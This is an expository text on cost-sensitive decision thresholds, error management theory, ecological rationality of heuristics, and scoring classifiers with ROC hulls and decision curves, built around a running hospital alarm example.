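$$\frac{C_{FP}}{C_{FN}} \times \frac{1-\text{specificity}}{\text{sensitivity}} \;<\; \frac{\pi}{1-\pi} \;<\; \frac{C_{FP}}{C_{FN}} \times \frac{\text{specificity}}{1-\text{sensitivity}}$$

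For this alarm, the odds must lie between 1/80 and 0.45, which means a base rate between about 1.2% and 31%. At the lower end, a flagged patient has a 9.1% risk, which is just enough to justify an alarm. At the upper end, an unflagged patient has the same risk, so staff should start checking unflagged patients too.

The range depends on the cost ratio. If the two errors cost the same, it runs from 11% to 82%, so at its original base rate of 10% the alarm made more errors than a rule that flagged nobody. If a miss costs fifty times as much as a false alarm, the range is about 0.25% to 8%, and checking everybody has a lower expected cost than using the alarm, even in the hospital where its developers trained it. These figures assume label shift, so sensitivity stays at 80% and specificity at 90%.

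### Moving the cut-off

A hospital with a base rate of 1% can change the alarm's threshold instead of keeping a bad alarm or having none. How much that helps depends on how the alarm scores healthy and sick patients. Suppose the scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of 0 for healthy patients and 2.12 for sick ones. A threshold of 1.28 then flags 10% of healthy patients and 80% of sick ones, the same rates as the original alarm.

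With such scores, the logarithm of the likelihood ratio rises in a straight line with the score. Write d for the separation of 2.12 and L for the likelihood ratio at which flagging begins to pay. The cheapest cut-off is

$$x^* = \frac{d}{2} + \frac{\ln L}{d} = 1.06 + \frac{\ln 9.9}{2.12} \approx 2.14$$

for a base rate of 1%. Per 1,000 patients, 10 of them sick, the policies compare as follows:

| Policy | Missed | False alarms | Cost |
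|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen cut-off, 1.28 | 2 | 99 | 119 |
| Cheapest cut-off, 2.14 | 5.1 | 16 | 67 |
| Flag nobody | 10 | 0 | 100 |

The higher cut-off produces three more misses (31 units) and 83 fewer false alarms. The patients it no longer flags are those who had the lowest scores among the patients flagged before. A score of exactly 1.28 is only 1.6 times as likely in a sick patient as in a healthy one, which at this hospital means a 1.6% risk of being sick, far below the 9% threshold.

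Many clinicians would refuse to install an alarm that misses half the sick. They may be right, but if so, they must think a miss is more than ten times as bad as a false alarm. A cut-off of 1.28 would be best in this hospital only if a miss were about 62 times as bad. Every cut-off implies such a ratio, even if nobody chose it. At the original hospital, 1.28 implies a ratio of about 5.6 to 1. With a ratio of ten, the best cut-off there would be 1.01, which would reduce the cost from 290 to about 273.

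When the scores are well calibrated and the threshold is the best one, the expected cost is never higher than that of the better constant policy, because whoever sets the threshold can always put it high enough to flag nobody or low enough to flag everybody. *Out of a hundred trials, how many errors does your speaker verifier make?* (2021) shows this for voice recognition. A frozen rule can exceed that limit, as the alarm does with 119 against 100.

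### Putting the costs in the threshold or in the scores

The formula for the threshold works only if a score of 9% means a 9% risk. *Analysis and Comparison of Classification Metrics* (2022) notes that with a poorly calibrated classifier the cost-based threshold is no longer the best, and users have to tune the threshold on data or recalibrate the scores. In an example from *Sample Complexity and Decision-Theoretic Guarantees for Bayesian Model Averaging over Decision Trees* (2026), a missed case of disease costs twice as much as a false alarm, so the threshold is 1/3. Using it in place of the customary 1/2 cuts the expected cost by 17.4%, and all of the saving comes from patients with a true risk of 40%. But an overconfident model, one that pushes its probabilities too far towards 0 or 1, gives those patients a score of 23%, which is below both thresholds, so the saving disappears.

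Another way to take account of costs is to build them into the scores during training. Many learning methods aim for accuracy and in effect use a threshold of 50%. A developer can leave that threshold alone and change the proportion of negative cases in the training data instead. Elkan proved how large the change has to be. To make a threshold of p₀ produce the decisions that p* would have produced on the original data, multiply the number of negative cases by

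$$\frac{p^*}{1-p^*} \times \frac{1-p_0}{p_0}$$

With p* at 1/11 and p₀ at 1/2, the factor is 1/10, so a developer with 100 positive and 900 negative training cases would keep 90 of the negatives, chosen at random. This gives the positives ten times their original weight relative to the negatives, so a patient whose true risk is 9% gets a score of 50%.

Elkan proves the theorem but advises against relying on it. Rebalancing has little effect on how some standard methods learn, and it does not correct the extreme probabilities that tend to come from naive Bayes classifiers, which treat the inputs as independent of one another within each class. Discarding 810 healthy patients also wastes information. Elkan recommends training on the data as they are and applying the costs afterwards.

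Keeping costs out of the scores is also useful when a rule will meet new environments. One trained model can serve many cost ratios if the costs are in the threshold, as *Misaligned by Design* (2025) points out, while methods that build the costs in during training need a new model whenever the costs change. But scores that lead to good decisions at the present threshold may be unreliable at a new one. According to *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025), a classifier can be calibrated at exactly one threshold and highly unreliable at all others. A hospital that moved such an alarm's threshold from 9% to 17% would not know how reliable the alarm would be.

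### Biases that suited past costs

Psychologists and doctors have used the same arithmetic to explain decision rules that natural selection shaped. In *Error Management Theory*, Haselton and Buss (2000) proposed that when one error consistently reduced reproductive success more than the other over evolutionary history, selection favoured minds that lean towards the less harmful error, even if they make more errors in total. They argued that missing a sexual opportunity harmed ancestral men's reproductive success more than a failed approach did, and predicted that men overestimate women's interest. For ancestral women, having sex with a man who then left was more harmful than doubting a faithful one, so they predicted that women underestimate men's commitment.

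The first study asked 217 students to rate statements on a seven-point scale. Women agreed more strongly than men that men avoid commitment (4.52 against 3.96). This fits the prediction, although nobody knows how much men really avoid commitment, and the men may have been flattering their own sex. The result for sexual interest was less specific than the theory requires. Men gave higher ratings than women (3.70 against 3.39), but they did so for the behaviour of both sexes, and a general tendency to see sexual interest in anyone's behaviour would produce the same pattern. A second study with 289 participants replicated the result for commitment.

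Haselton and Nettle (2006), in *The Paranoid Optimist*, express the theory in terms of signal detection and use the likelihood-ratio cut-off given above. In their example, an animal sees a long thin object in a place with nine sticks for every snake. If a miss costs ten times as much as a needless jump, the base rate and costs match the running example, so the cut-off is 0.9. (They report 0.82, which their formula does not give if correct decisions have no cost.) If a miss costs fifty times as much, the cut-off falls to 0.18. The animal should then jump even when the object looks five times as typical of a stick as of a snake. Since sticks are also nine times as common, such an object is 45 times as likely to be a stick as a snake.

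*The smoke detector principle* (Nesse, 2018) applies the idea to the body's defences, such as pain, fever, cough and panic. Fleeing from a noise costs the same whether or not a lion made it, and Nesse assumes that fleeing gives complete protection. Both entries in the flagged row of Elkan's table therefore equal the cost of fleeing, and the threshold is that cost divided by the cost of an attack. If fleeing uses 100 calories and an attack does harm equivalent to losing 10,000, the animal should flee from any noise that has at least a 1% chance of coming from a lion.

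Nesse concludes that 99% of such flights will be false alarms and that this is normal. Strictly, the 99% applies only to noises right at the threshold. Some noises are clearer, so the overall share of false alarms will be lower. Nesse calls the principle a restatement of Pascal's wager, the argument that believing in God is the safer bet because the harm from wrongly disbelieving is so great. The principle helps explain why doctors can usually suppress a cough or a fever safely, though Nesse mentions patients who get pneumonia because their cough was suppressed too much after surgery.

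Selection can only fit a bias to the costs that ancestors faced, so the bias can persist after those costs change. Haselton and Nettle note that people readily learn to fear snakes and spiders but have little fear of electrical outlets, which are now far more dangerous to most of them. They offer a similar explanation for why many people cooperate in laboratory games that strangers play only once, where cheating has no consequences. In small ancestral groups, people nearly always met again, and a reputation for cheating could be ruinous. Modern players may be applying a threshold that was right for those groups and stayed fixed when the costs changed.

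### Biased beliefs or cautious actions

A man who approaches every woman in a bar may believe that they all like him, or he may know that hardly any do and not much mind rejection. McKay and Efferson (2010), in *The Subtleties of Error Management*, say that error management theory blurs this distinction. In their example, George Clooney needs only a 1% chance of success to make an approach worthwhile, and he knows that 2% of women would welcome one. He will therefore approach every woman and be turned down 98% of the time, without any false belief. They argue that if the theory is only that people lean towards the less harmful error, it adds nothing to expected utility theory.

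McKay and Efferson's sharper objection is that a false belief may not help at all. Haselton and Nettle cite experiments in which listeners judged sounds that grew louder to be closer and faster than matched sounds that grew fainter. They explain this as a safety margin, because it is better to be ready too early than too late. McKay and Efferson reply that it would be better still to estimate the arrival time correctly and get out of the way early. An accurate belief with a cautious threshold for acting does everything the biased belief does and can also be used for other decisions. A false belief can therefore help only if something stops the mind from forming an accurate one.

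Johnson, Blumstein and colleagues, including Haselton, accept this in *The evolution of error* (2013) and suggest possible constraints. One is that brains cannot keep accurate records of how often each error happens and how much harm it does. A built-in bias may also be faster or use fewer resources, or selection may have been able to reach it in small steps when the better design would have required a temporary loss of fitness. In *On evolutionary explanations of cognitive biases* (2013), Marshall, Trimmer and colleagues agree that a biased belief can be optimal, but they ask for a more detailed account of the mechanisms that impose such constraints. Johnson and colleagues' reply makes the theory coherent, but it doesn't show that any particular human bias arose in this way.

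Behaviour alone cannot distinguish a biased belief from a cautious threshold, because both lead to the same actions. Efferson, McKay and Fehr (2020), in *The evolution of distorted beliefs vs. mistaken choices under asymmetric error costs*, tried to separate the two with 670 people in Zurich. Participants guessed whether a hidden state was red or blue, where red had a probability of 1/3. Each received a private hint that was right 60% of the time. In some sessions both errors cost 6 Swiss francs, and in others wrongly guessing blue cost 12. Some instructions also described the payments in the red state as rewards and punishments, to trigger a supposed evolved tendency to suspect hidden agents.

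The change in costs raised the share of red guesses from 16.9% to 58.8%, while the wording had no detectable effect. The threshold formula predicts a jump of about this size. A red hint raises the chance of red from 33% to 43%, which is below the threshold of 1/2 for equal costs but above the threshold of 1/3 for unequal ones. People who relied only on their own hints and followed the formula exactly would never guess red when costs were equal, and would guess it after every red hint, about 47% of the time, when costs were unequal. A cost ratio of only two was enough because the threshold falls fastest when the ratio is close to one. The result for the wording is weaker evidence because, as Efferson and colleagues acknowledge, the wording may not have triggered the bias.

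Another difficulty is that the theory can predict a bias in either direction, depending on which error used to do more harm, and nobody can measure how much harm each did in the distant past. *The Interpersonal ELIZA Effect* (2026) uses the theory to explain why people credit others with more understanding than they have, and openly assumes the difference in harm that this explanation requires. The opposite assumption would have let the theory explain an underestimate just as easily.

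The dispute over belief and action also matters for machines, because training a classifier on a rebalanced dataset makes it overestimate the risk while its threshold stays at 50%. According to error management theory, selection biased the mind in the same way. Clooney is like a calibrated classifier with a low threshold. If rejections become more painful, he only has to raise his threshold, while the man who thinks everyone likes him has to correct his beliefs first.

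### When the same danger comes back

Every calculation so far has kept the cost of each error fixed while the base rate changed. *The erroneous signals of detection theory* (Trimmer, Ehlman and colleagues, 2017) shows that, for an animal that faces the same danger repeatedly, this can get even the direction of the answer wrong. The model animal must build up ten units of energy before it can reproduce. It uses one unit in every period and gains two if it forages. It dies if it forages while a predator is near, and it starves if its energy runs out. In each period it receives a noisy signal of danger and decides whether to flee. The signals are normally distributed with a separation of 2, close to that of the scores in the running example.

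In one example, an animal has five units of energy and faces a 10% risk of a predator. Missing a predator is then about 17.5 times as harmful as fleeing needlessly, and the best cut-off is 0.67. If the risk doubles to 20% and this ratio stays the same, the standard formula lowers the cut-off to 0.26, so the animal should flee more readily. But in the full model the cut-off rises, so the animal should ignore some signals that would have made it flee when predators were rarer.

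This is because fleeing only postpones the danger. An animal that flees loses a unit of energy and has to forage longer later, with just as many predators around. In a dangerous world its prospects are also worse whatever it does, so it has less to lose by dying now. The threshold formula still holds for each decision, but the costs in it depend on the base rate, so anyone who changes the base rate has to recalculate them.

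The reversal does not hold if danger comes and goes, so that a risky moment will probably soon pass, or if fleeing uses no energy. In either case, fleeing readily is right again. When the animal may die of something it cannot control, such as disease, the best cut-off first falls and then rises as predators become more common. Trimmer and colleagues cite an experiment in which cichlid fish that had lived with frequent danger reacted less to each alarm cue than fish from a safer background, but they describe the overall evidence as mixed. Later work such as *The evolution of eavesdropping on heterospecific alarm calls* (2023) starts from fixed costs and then adds energy reserves that run down.

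Hospital alarms can have the same problem, since the harm from a false alarm depends on what else the staff have to do. When sepsis alerts surged in the spring of 2020, each false alert a nurse answered probably kept more of the other patients waiting. If that doubled the harm from a false alarm and left the harm from a miss the same, the right threshold would have risen from 9% to 17%, even for patients whose risk had not changed.

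## Fitting the structure of a rule to the structure of its environment

Moving a threshold changes how many patients an alarm flags, but not the order in which it ranks them. That order depends on which variables the rule uses and how it combines them. A combination that ranks patients well in one hospital can rank them badly in another, and changing the threshold won't correct the ranking.

Psychologists who study human judgement have worked on this problem for decades. They call a rule ecologically rational if it performs well in a particular environment, even if it ignores most of the available pieces of information, or cues. Hertwig, Leuker and colleagues (2022), in *Studies in Ecological Rationality*, trace the idea to Herbert Simon, who argued in 1956 that an organism can manage with a simple rule if its surroundings have the right properties. On this view, judging whether a rule is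 good requires naming the environment and the rival rules. Brighton (2020), in *Statistical foundations of ecological rationality*, stresses that claims of ecological rationality are comparative. A rule can do better than its named rivals without being the best possible.

Much of the research compares rules for choosing between two options. Multiple regression weights the cues to best fit past data and adds them up. The equal-weights rule adds up the cues without weighting them. Take-the-best checks the cues one at a time, starting with the most valid, and picks an option based on the first cue that distinguishes them. A one-cue rule checks only the most valid cue. All except regression are heuristics, meaning they ignore part of the information.

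### One cue against a weighted sum

Suppose one intensive-care bed is free and a doctor must give it to the sicker of two patients. The validity of a cue is its correlation with the outcome, which here is how sick the patient is. (Some researchers instead define it as the share of correct choices among the pairs that the cue distinguishes.) Suppose temperature has a validity of 0.7, age and white-cell count each have a validity of 0.2, and the three cues are uncorrelated.

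Hogarth and Karelaia (2006), in *On heuristic and linear models of judgment*, an early version of an article published in 2007, derive the accuracy of such rules from these correlations. If everything is normally distributed and a rule's score has a correlation of r with the outcome, their equation reduces to

$$P(\text{correct choice}) = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arcsin r}{\pi}$$

For the one-cue rule, r is simply the validity of the cue. For k equally weighted cues with an average correlation of c between them,

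$$r = \frac{\text{sum of the validities}}{\sqrt{k + k(k-1)\,c}}$$

which is 1.1/√3, or 0.64, in this hospital. Now suppose the hospital starts giving patients a fever-lowering drug on arrival, and the validity of temperature drops to 0.3. The table also includes a weighted sum whose weights were the best possible before the change and stayed frozen afterwards.

| Rule | Correct choices before | Correct choices after |
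|---|---|---|
| Temperature alone | 74.7% | 59.7% |
| Equal weights | 71.9% | 63.2% |
| Best weights from before, frozen | 77.2% | 62.5% |

Temperature alone beats the equally weighted sum before the change and loses to it afterwards. The two perform equally well when the validity of temperature is about 0.55. The frozen best weights beat temperature alone both before and after the change, but afterwards they do slightly worse than equal weights because they still rely mostly on the cue that has deteriorated.

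Refitting the weights to the new data would hardly help. It would raise the accuracy of the weighted sum from 62.5% to 63.5%. Hogarth and Karelaia use an older result, the lens model equation, that explains why. If the errors in the rule's scores are unrelated to the errors in the best linear prediction, the correlation r is a product of three factors:

$$r = \text{matching} \times \text{predictability} \times \text{consistency}$$

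Matching is how closely the rule's predictions agree with those of the best weights. Predictability is how well the best weights predict the outcome. Consistency is how reliably the judge applies the weights, which is always 1 for a frozen rule. In the example, matching falls only from 1 to 0.93, while predictability falls from 0.75 to 0.41. The hospital has lost information that no choice of weights can recover, so it needs a better cue more than new weights.

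### Redundancy and dominance

Cues are redundant if they repeat one another. If the three cues above had the same validities as before the drug but a correlation of 0.5 with each other, equal weighting would fall from 71.9% to 64.8% accuracy. Temperature alone would still be right 74.7% of the time. Adding the weaker cues would bring in little new information and reduce the relative weight given to temperature.

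A cue is dominant if it outweighs all the others combined. If three yes-or-no cues have weights of 4, 2 and 1, the two weaker cues add up to only 3, so they can never overturn the first, and take-the-best makes the same choices as the full weighted sum. With weights of 3, 2 and 2, the weaker cues add up to 4. The weighted sum then ranks a patient with both weaker signs above a patient with only the first sign when a hospital bed is assigned, while take-the-best ranks them the other way round. A hospital could therefore use take-the-best for years without losing accuracy, then begin to make avoidable mistakes once the weaker signs became a little more informative.

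Hogarth and Karelaia combined these properties in sets of artificial environments with three cues each. In four of the sets, they varied how steeply validity fell from the best cue to the worst, how redundant the cues were, and how valid the best cue was.

| Decline in validity | Redundancy | Most accurate heuristics |
|---|---|---|
| Steep (each cue half as valid as the one before) | Low | Take-the-best |
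| Steep | Higher | The single best cue |
| Flatter | Low | Equal weights if the best cue's validity is below 0.50, otherwise take-the-best |
| Flatter | Higher | The single best cue is among the best |

Their version of take-the-best moves on to the next cue if the options differ by less than half a standard deviation on the current one. This helps if the next cue adds new information, but not if it mostly repeats the last one. The differences between rules were largest where outcomes were easy to predict, and noise and redundancy both reduced them. Sensible rules disagreed in only 8% to 30% of the cases examined.

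Hogarth and Karelaia also compared the heuristics with people who try to weigh all the cues. They multiplied matching by consistency to measure what they call linear cognitive ability, where 1 is perfect. With equally valid cues and little redundancy, a person needed an ability above 0.62 to beat a single cue. With unequal validities and similarly low redundancy, the threshold rose to 0.80. In the four sets in the table, even an ability of 0.9 was not enough to beat the best heuristic once the best cue had a validity above 0.60. From a meta-analysis of some 250 judgement tasks, they concluded that most people do better with a suitable heuristic, provided they know which one is suitable. Choosing the wrong cue, or checking the cues in the wrong order, can reduce accuracy by more than a heuristic improves it.

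These results apply less directly to machines. A computer applies its weights with perfect consistency, and with unlimited data its matching would be perfect too. Hogarth and Karelaia assume that the best possible predictor is a weighted sum, so no rule can predict better than a fully informed regression in their environments. Another rule can still outpredict a real regression if the environment has changed since training or if the developers had too little data to estimate the weights.

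### Predicting from few data

Brighton illustrates the second problem with a burglar in Baltimore County who committed 15 burglaries while living at one address. Two methods predict the address from the crime locations. The centroid method averages their coordinates. A richer model assumes that burglars are less likely to strike the farther they are from home, and computes for every cell of the map the probability that the burglar lives there. With all 15 locations, the richer model found the home almost exactly, and the centroid was about 1.5 km off. Brighton then repeatedly drew smaller samples from the 15 crimes. With fewer than nine crimes, the centroid was closer to the home on average.

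The explanation comes from splitting up the expected squared error. Imagine training the same method on many different samples. Let f be the prediction from one sample, f̄ the average prediction over all samples, and h the true value. Then

$$\text{expected squared error} = \underbrace{(\bar f - h)^2}_{\text{bias}^2} + \underbrace{\text{average of } (f-\bar f)^2}_{\text{variance}} + \text{noise}$$

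Bias is how far the method is off on average. Variance is how much its predictions vary from sample to sample, and noise is the error that would remain even if the method knew the true value. The centroid has high bias for this burglar, who does not live in the middle of the crimes, but its variance is low. The richer model has almost no bias when it has all the data, but on small samples its predictions vary so widely that this adds more error than the centroid's bias does. This is a single burglar, and Brighton asks whether the near-perfect prediction was luck, but the reversal still shows that the amount of data can decide which method is better.

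A hospital faces the same choice whenever it estimates the risk of a small group. Suppose 10% of its patients have a disease, but the true rate among transferred patients is 16%. An estimate of 10% for the transferred patients has a squared bias of 0.06², or 0.0036, and no variance. The observed rate among n transferred patients has no bias but has a variance of 0.16 × 0.84/n. With 20 patients this is 0.0067, so the biased estimate is better, and it stays better up to 37 patients. With 100 patients the variance is 0.0013, so the group's own rate is clearly better.

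Todd and Brighton (2015), in *Building the Theory of Ecological Rationality*, treat this trade-off as a way to design heuristics. A researcher can start with a complex model and deliberately bias and simplify it, rather than start with simple steps that people can plausibly carry out. The result often outperforms the original model. The trade-off also explains an apparent conflict between two findings. Hertwig and colleagues report that heuristics do relatively better as uncertainty grows, but in Hogarth and Karelaia's environments, people who weighed all the cues fell further behind the heuristics as outcomes became more predictable. Hogarth and Karelaia held linear ability constant, whereas with real data, uncertainty makes the weights harder to estimate, which hurts the complex rule most.

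### What is left to change in a frozen rule

Variance describes what could have happened with other training samples. Once developers freeze a rule, they have used one sample, and whatever accident it contained is now a fixed part of the rule. For a yes-or-no outcome, let f(x) be the frozen prediction for input x and η(x) the true chance that the case is positive. The expected squared error at x is then

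$$\bigl(f(x)-\eta(x)\bigr)^2 + \eta(x)\bigl(1-\eta(x)\bigr)$$

The first term is the gap between prediction and truth, which combines the method's bias with chance effects of the training sample, and the second is noise. Covariate shift changes neither term at any given input, while label shift and concept shift change η(x) and so usually change both. A pipeline fault can widen the gap by feeding the rule a wrong x. Variance across training samples becomes relevant again only if someone retrains the rule.

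Suppose 6 of the 20 transferred patients had the disease, so the hospital froze its estimate at 30%. If the true rate is 16%, the expected squared error is 0.154, of which 0.0196 comes from the gap between the estimate and the true rate and 0.1344 from noise. If the true rate later rises to 25%, the gap term falls to 0.0025, but noise rises to 0.1875 and the total to 0.19. The squared error increases even though the estimate is now closer to the true rate. Someone who monitored only the total would conclude that the rule now fits worse.

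The gap may not matter for decisions either. If a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm, the decision threshold is 9%. Estimates of 10% and 30% are both above it, as are true risks of 16% and 25%, so either estimate leads to the right decision.

### Common cases and important cases

Averages can also mislead about accuracy. *Made to Measure* (Bullock and Todd, 1999) describes students who ask two professors which of two job offers to accept. The first professor is right about 80% of all possible pairs of universities and the second about 70%. The students may still be right to prefer the second professor if the first one's mistakes concern the choices that come up most often or matter most.

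Suppose there are ten possible questions. The first professor is wrong about two of them. The second is right about those two but wrong about three others. If half of the questions students ask are the two the first professor gets wrong, the first professor is right 50% of the time and the second 81%. A frozen alarm is in the first professor's position if the patients it misjudges go from rare to common.

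Bullock and Todd tested the effect of frequency by having decision rules pick the larger of two German cities. The task used 83 cities and nine yes-or-no cues, such as having a football team in the top league. They made some pairs up to 100 times as common as others and compared regression, equal weights, take-the-best and a rule that checked cues in random order. All four became more accurate when large cities or very unequal pairs came up more often, and less accurate when small cities or similar pairs did.

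Bullock and Todd had refitted every rule to each environment, so outdated weights were not the problem. They attribute it to the cues, which came from almanacs that mostly record facts that distinguish large cities. Hospital records may have a similar bias, since staff record what helps with their usual patients. If so, retraining on an unusual group of patients would not restore the alarm's accuracy. The random-order rule uses only the direction of each cue, which reversed in 5 of 72 combinations of cue and environment, always for one of the two weakest cues. The rule therefore stayed almost the same across environments, much like a frozen rule, but its accuracy still rose and fell with that of the other rules.

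Bullock and Todd's other experiment varied how much each case mattered. Simulated foragers had to eat or reject mushrooms from a database of 8,124 specimens, using 20 yes-or-no features of each. The first of four scoring schemes gave a point for every correct classification, and the second gave different rewards and penalties for eating and rejecting. In the third, the value of a meal depended on the mushroom's smell, and in the fourth, a single poisonous meal was fatal. For each scheme, they bred rules over 5,000 generations by copying the most successful ones with small random changes. Of the 93 best rules, only two appeared under more than one scheme.

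The best rules from the first three schemes classified about the same number of mushrooms correctly but got different ones wrong, so rules from the first two schemes did worse when the stakes depended on smell. The difference was largest where poison was fatal. Rules bred for that environment rejected about one in ten edible mushrooms and accepted no poisonous ones, while the others accepted a few poisonous ones. A rule that ordered its cues by overall validity rejected every mushroom there.

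The same problem can affect the hospital alarm, which misses 20 of every 100 sick patients at a cost of 10 each, or 200 in total. But suppose 50 of those 100 patients have a mild illness, where a miss costs 2, and 50 have a severe one, where a miss costs 18. The average cost of a miss across the 100 patients is still 10. Missing 20 mild cases costs 40 and missing 20 severe cases costs 360, although the alarm's sensitivity is 80% either way. If the alarm's misses fall on the mild cases and a new strain makes those cases dangerous, the misses will cost more but the sensitivity will stay the same.

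### Declaring a fit after the fact

Anyone can explain a rule's success after the fact by saying that it fitted its environment, and its failure by saying that it didn't. Error management theory has the same weakness.

Bullock and Todd can explain why rules for the deadly environment relied on spore colour and habitat, since both cues help to rule out poisonous mushrooms without rejecting many edible ones. But they call this a post-hoc analysis and concede that other cues did this even better, yet the rules hardly used them. Gill colour had the fifth-highest validity, but none of the best rules used it. Bullock and Todd also accept that it is circular to infer past environments from present behaviour and then explain the behaviour by those environments. They argue that this circularity is harmless because each round produces new predictions to test. This is true only if somebody tests them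 and is prepared to give up the explanation when the predictions fail.

A better reply is to state in advance when each rule should be more accurate. Hogarth and Karelaia's equations require only the correlations between the cues and the outcome and among the cues. A hospital can measure these, predict which rule will be more accurate, and check the prediction on new patients. In the example above, equal weights should become more accurate than temperature alone once the validity of temperature falls below 0.55. If the hospital measures a validity of 0.4 and temperature alone is still clearly better, either the explanation or one of its assumptions, such as normally distributed scores, is wrong.

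Researchers also have to name the relevant property in advance, because otherwise they can nearly always find one that matches the result. Hertwig and colleagues list at least eight properties that affect how well simple rules do, including predictability, sample size, redundancy and the distribution of weights. Artificial tests are also limited in what they show about natural environments. Hogarth and Karelaia describe work by Shanteau and Thomas, who built environments to be friendly or unfriendly to particular rules and found the expected differences, but did not establish how often either kind occurs naturally.

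The stated conditions should also include the amount of data. Brighton could find no study of criminal profiling that varied the number of crimes for a single offender. A researcher who tested both methods on all 15 Baltimore burglaries would have recommended the richer model, which would have predicted the burglar's address less accurately than the simpler one when the police had data on only five crimes.

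## Scoring a rule for a range of possible environments

It is hard to predict whether a rule will do well without knowing what conditions it will meet. A company that sells a disease alarm to many hospitals may know only that between 0.1% and 5% of patients will have the disease. To choose which alarm to sell, it needs a way to score alarms over that whole range.

### What accuracy and the AUC take for granted

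Accuracy treats a miss and a false alarm as equally bad and describes performance only at the base rate of the test data, but it is still popular. Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025), in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, used a language model to survey 2,610 papers from three 2024 machine-learning conferences. At two of the conferences, more than half of the papers on yes-or-no classifiers reported accuracy. Researchers at the third, a health conference, favoured the AUC.

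The AUC depends on neither the base rate nor the threshold, so it can be computed when both are uncertain. But two alarms with the same AUC can perform very differently at the threshold in use. Provost and Fawcett, in *Robust Classification for Imprecise Environments*, imagine 100 cases, half of them positive. One ranking puts 20 of the positives at the top and orders the rest at random. Another puts 20 of the negatives at the bottom and orders the rest at random. Both have an AUC of 0.7. If staff have time to check 20 cases, the first ranking finds 20 positives and the second about 12. If they can check 80, the first finds about 42 and the second finds all 50.

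The AUC also ignores calibration. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* adds that for a calibrated model, the AUC amounts to an average of accuracy over many base rates, with weights determined by the model's own scores. Comparing two such alarms by AUC can therefore mean judging them on different mixes of base rates, as if they had been tested in different sets of hospitals.

### ROC curves and their convex hull

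A plot of sensitivity against the false-alarm rate shows the two kinds of error separately. The alarm in the running example is the point with a false-alarm rate of 10% and a sensitivity of 80%. Lowering the threshold moves the point up and to the right, and the points for all thresholds form the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. Under label shift, a frozen alarm stays at the same point whatever the base rate. Under other shifts the point can move, and the curve from the test data is no longer reliable.

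Costs and base rates enter the plot as straight lines. Two alarms have the same expected cost if the line through their points has the slope

$$\frac{\text{difference in sensitivity}}{\text{difference in false-alarm rate}} = \frac{1-\pi}{\pi}\times\frac{C_{FP}}{C_{FN}}$$

The right-hand side is the likelihood-ratio cut-off for known conditions. The alarm with the lowest expected loss is the last point that a line with this slope touches as it moves towards the top left corner.

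Suppose the company has three alarms with frozen thresholds, and a miss costs ten times as much as a false alarm:

| Policy | Sick patients flagged | Healthy patients flagged | Cheapest at base rates of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag nobody | 0% | 0% | under 0.4% |
| Strict alarm | 50% | 2% | 0.4% to 2.6% |
| Middle alarm | 60% | 6% | never |
| Original alarm | 80% | 10% | 2.6% to 31% |
| Flag everybody | 100% | 100% | over 31% |

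Choosing at random between the strict and original alarms can work better than using the middle alarm. If the hospital tosses a coin for each patient and uses the strict alarm on heads and the original alarm on tails, it flags 6% of healthy patients and 65% of sick ones. A different cost ratio would change the base rates in the table but would never make the middle alarm the lowest-cost choice.

Provost and Fawcett generalise this with the convex hull, the shape of a string stretched tight over the points from above. They prove that for any costs and any base rate, some alarm at a corner of the hull has the lowest expected cost. The company can therefore discard all alarms below the hull without knowing anything about its customers. If it roughly knows the costs and base rate, it can discard more. In one of their examples, negatives are five times as common as positives, a false alarm costs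 $10 to $20 and a miss costs $200 to $250. This gives slopes between 1/5 and 1/2, and one classifier is best across that range, with only small changes to its threshold. For slopes from 1/2 to 3, three different classifiers are each best in part of the range.

The hull is needed because it seems rare for one classifier to be best under all conditions. Provost and Fawcett cite Andrew Bradley's study of six learning methods on six medical datasets, in which no method was best under all conditions on any dataset. In their own study with Ron Kohavi, one method was best under all conditions on only one of ten datasets.

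Their solution is to keep every classifier on the hull and switch between them as conditions change. An operator adjusts a single setting, in one direction if there are too many false alarms and in the other if there are too few cases. This hybrid does at least as well as the best available classifier under any conditions, provided that the ROC curves are accurate and someone can adjust the setting. Nobody can do that with a frozen rule, so the hull narrows the choice to the strict and original alarms but doesn't determine which to install.

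### How the threshold will be chosen

Even a full description of the possible environments is not enough to score a model, according to Hernández-Orallo, Flach and Ferri (2011), in *Threshold Choice Methods*. One also has to say how users will set the threshold once they know the costs. The paper compares two models on one test set, a naive Bayes model and a decision tree. Naive Bayes has the higher AUC (0.79 against 0.67), but the tree has the better Brier score, which is the mean squared error of the predicted probabilities (0.24 against 0.33). Hernández-Orallo and colleagues then averaged the loss over all possible divisions of cost between misses and false alarms, using three ways of setting the threshold:

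| How users set the threshold | Loss, naive Bayes | Loss, decision tree |
|---|---|---|
| Always at 0.5 | 0.510 | 0.375 |
| From the costs, taking scores as probabilities | 0.328 | 0.231 |
| To flag a share of cases that rises with the cost of a miss | 0.188 | 0.248 |

Naive Bayes ranks cases well but gives poor probabilities. It therefore has the lowest loss in the table when users rely only on its ranking, but a higher loss than the tree when they treat its scores as probabilities. Under this average over costs, the loss depends only on accuracy if the threshold is fixed, equals the Brier score if users trust the probabilities to set the threshold, and falls linearly as the AUC rises if they set it by choosing the share of cases to flag.

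Accuracy is the right measure for a frozen rule if every division of cost between a miss and a false alarm is equally likely. The two errors are then equally bad on average, so the expected loss is the error rate. But few hospitals would accept that premise, because it gives half of the weight to cases in which a false alarm is worse than a miss, and only 9% to cases in which a miss is at least ten times as bad as a false alarm. A hospital that is sure a miss is worse needs an average over a narrower range of cost divisions.

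### Net benefit and decision curves

Medical researchers often express the value of an alarm as a number of patients. Net benefit counts the true positives and subtracts the false positives, weighted by how bad a false alarm is compared with a miss. If t is the risk at which flagging a patient begins to pay, then

$$\text{net benefit} = \pi\cdot\text{sensitivity} - (1-\pi)(1-\text{specificity})\,\frac{t}{1-t}$$

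If a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm, t is 1/11 and the weight is 1/10. Per 1,000 patients at the original hospital, the alarm has a net benefit of 80 − 90/10 = 71, the same as finding 71 sick patients with no false alarms. Flagging everybody has a net benefit of 10, and flagging nobody has a net benefit of 0.

A decision curve plots net benefit against t, so readers who weigh misses and false alarms differently can each look up their own value. At a base rate of 10%, the alarm beats both flagging everybody and flagging nobody for any t between 2.4% and 47%, so it is worth using for anyone who thinks a miss is between about 1.1 and 40 times as bad as a false alarm. This calculation keeps the alarm's errors fixed. Published decision curves usually move the model's threshold along with t, which makes a frozen alarm look more adaptable than it is.

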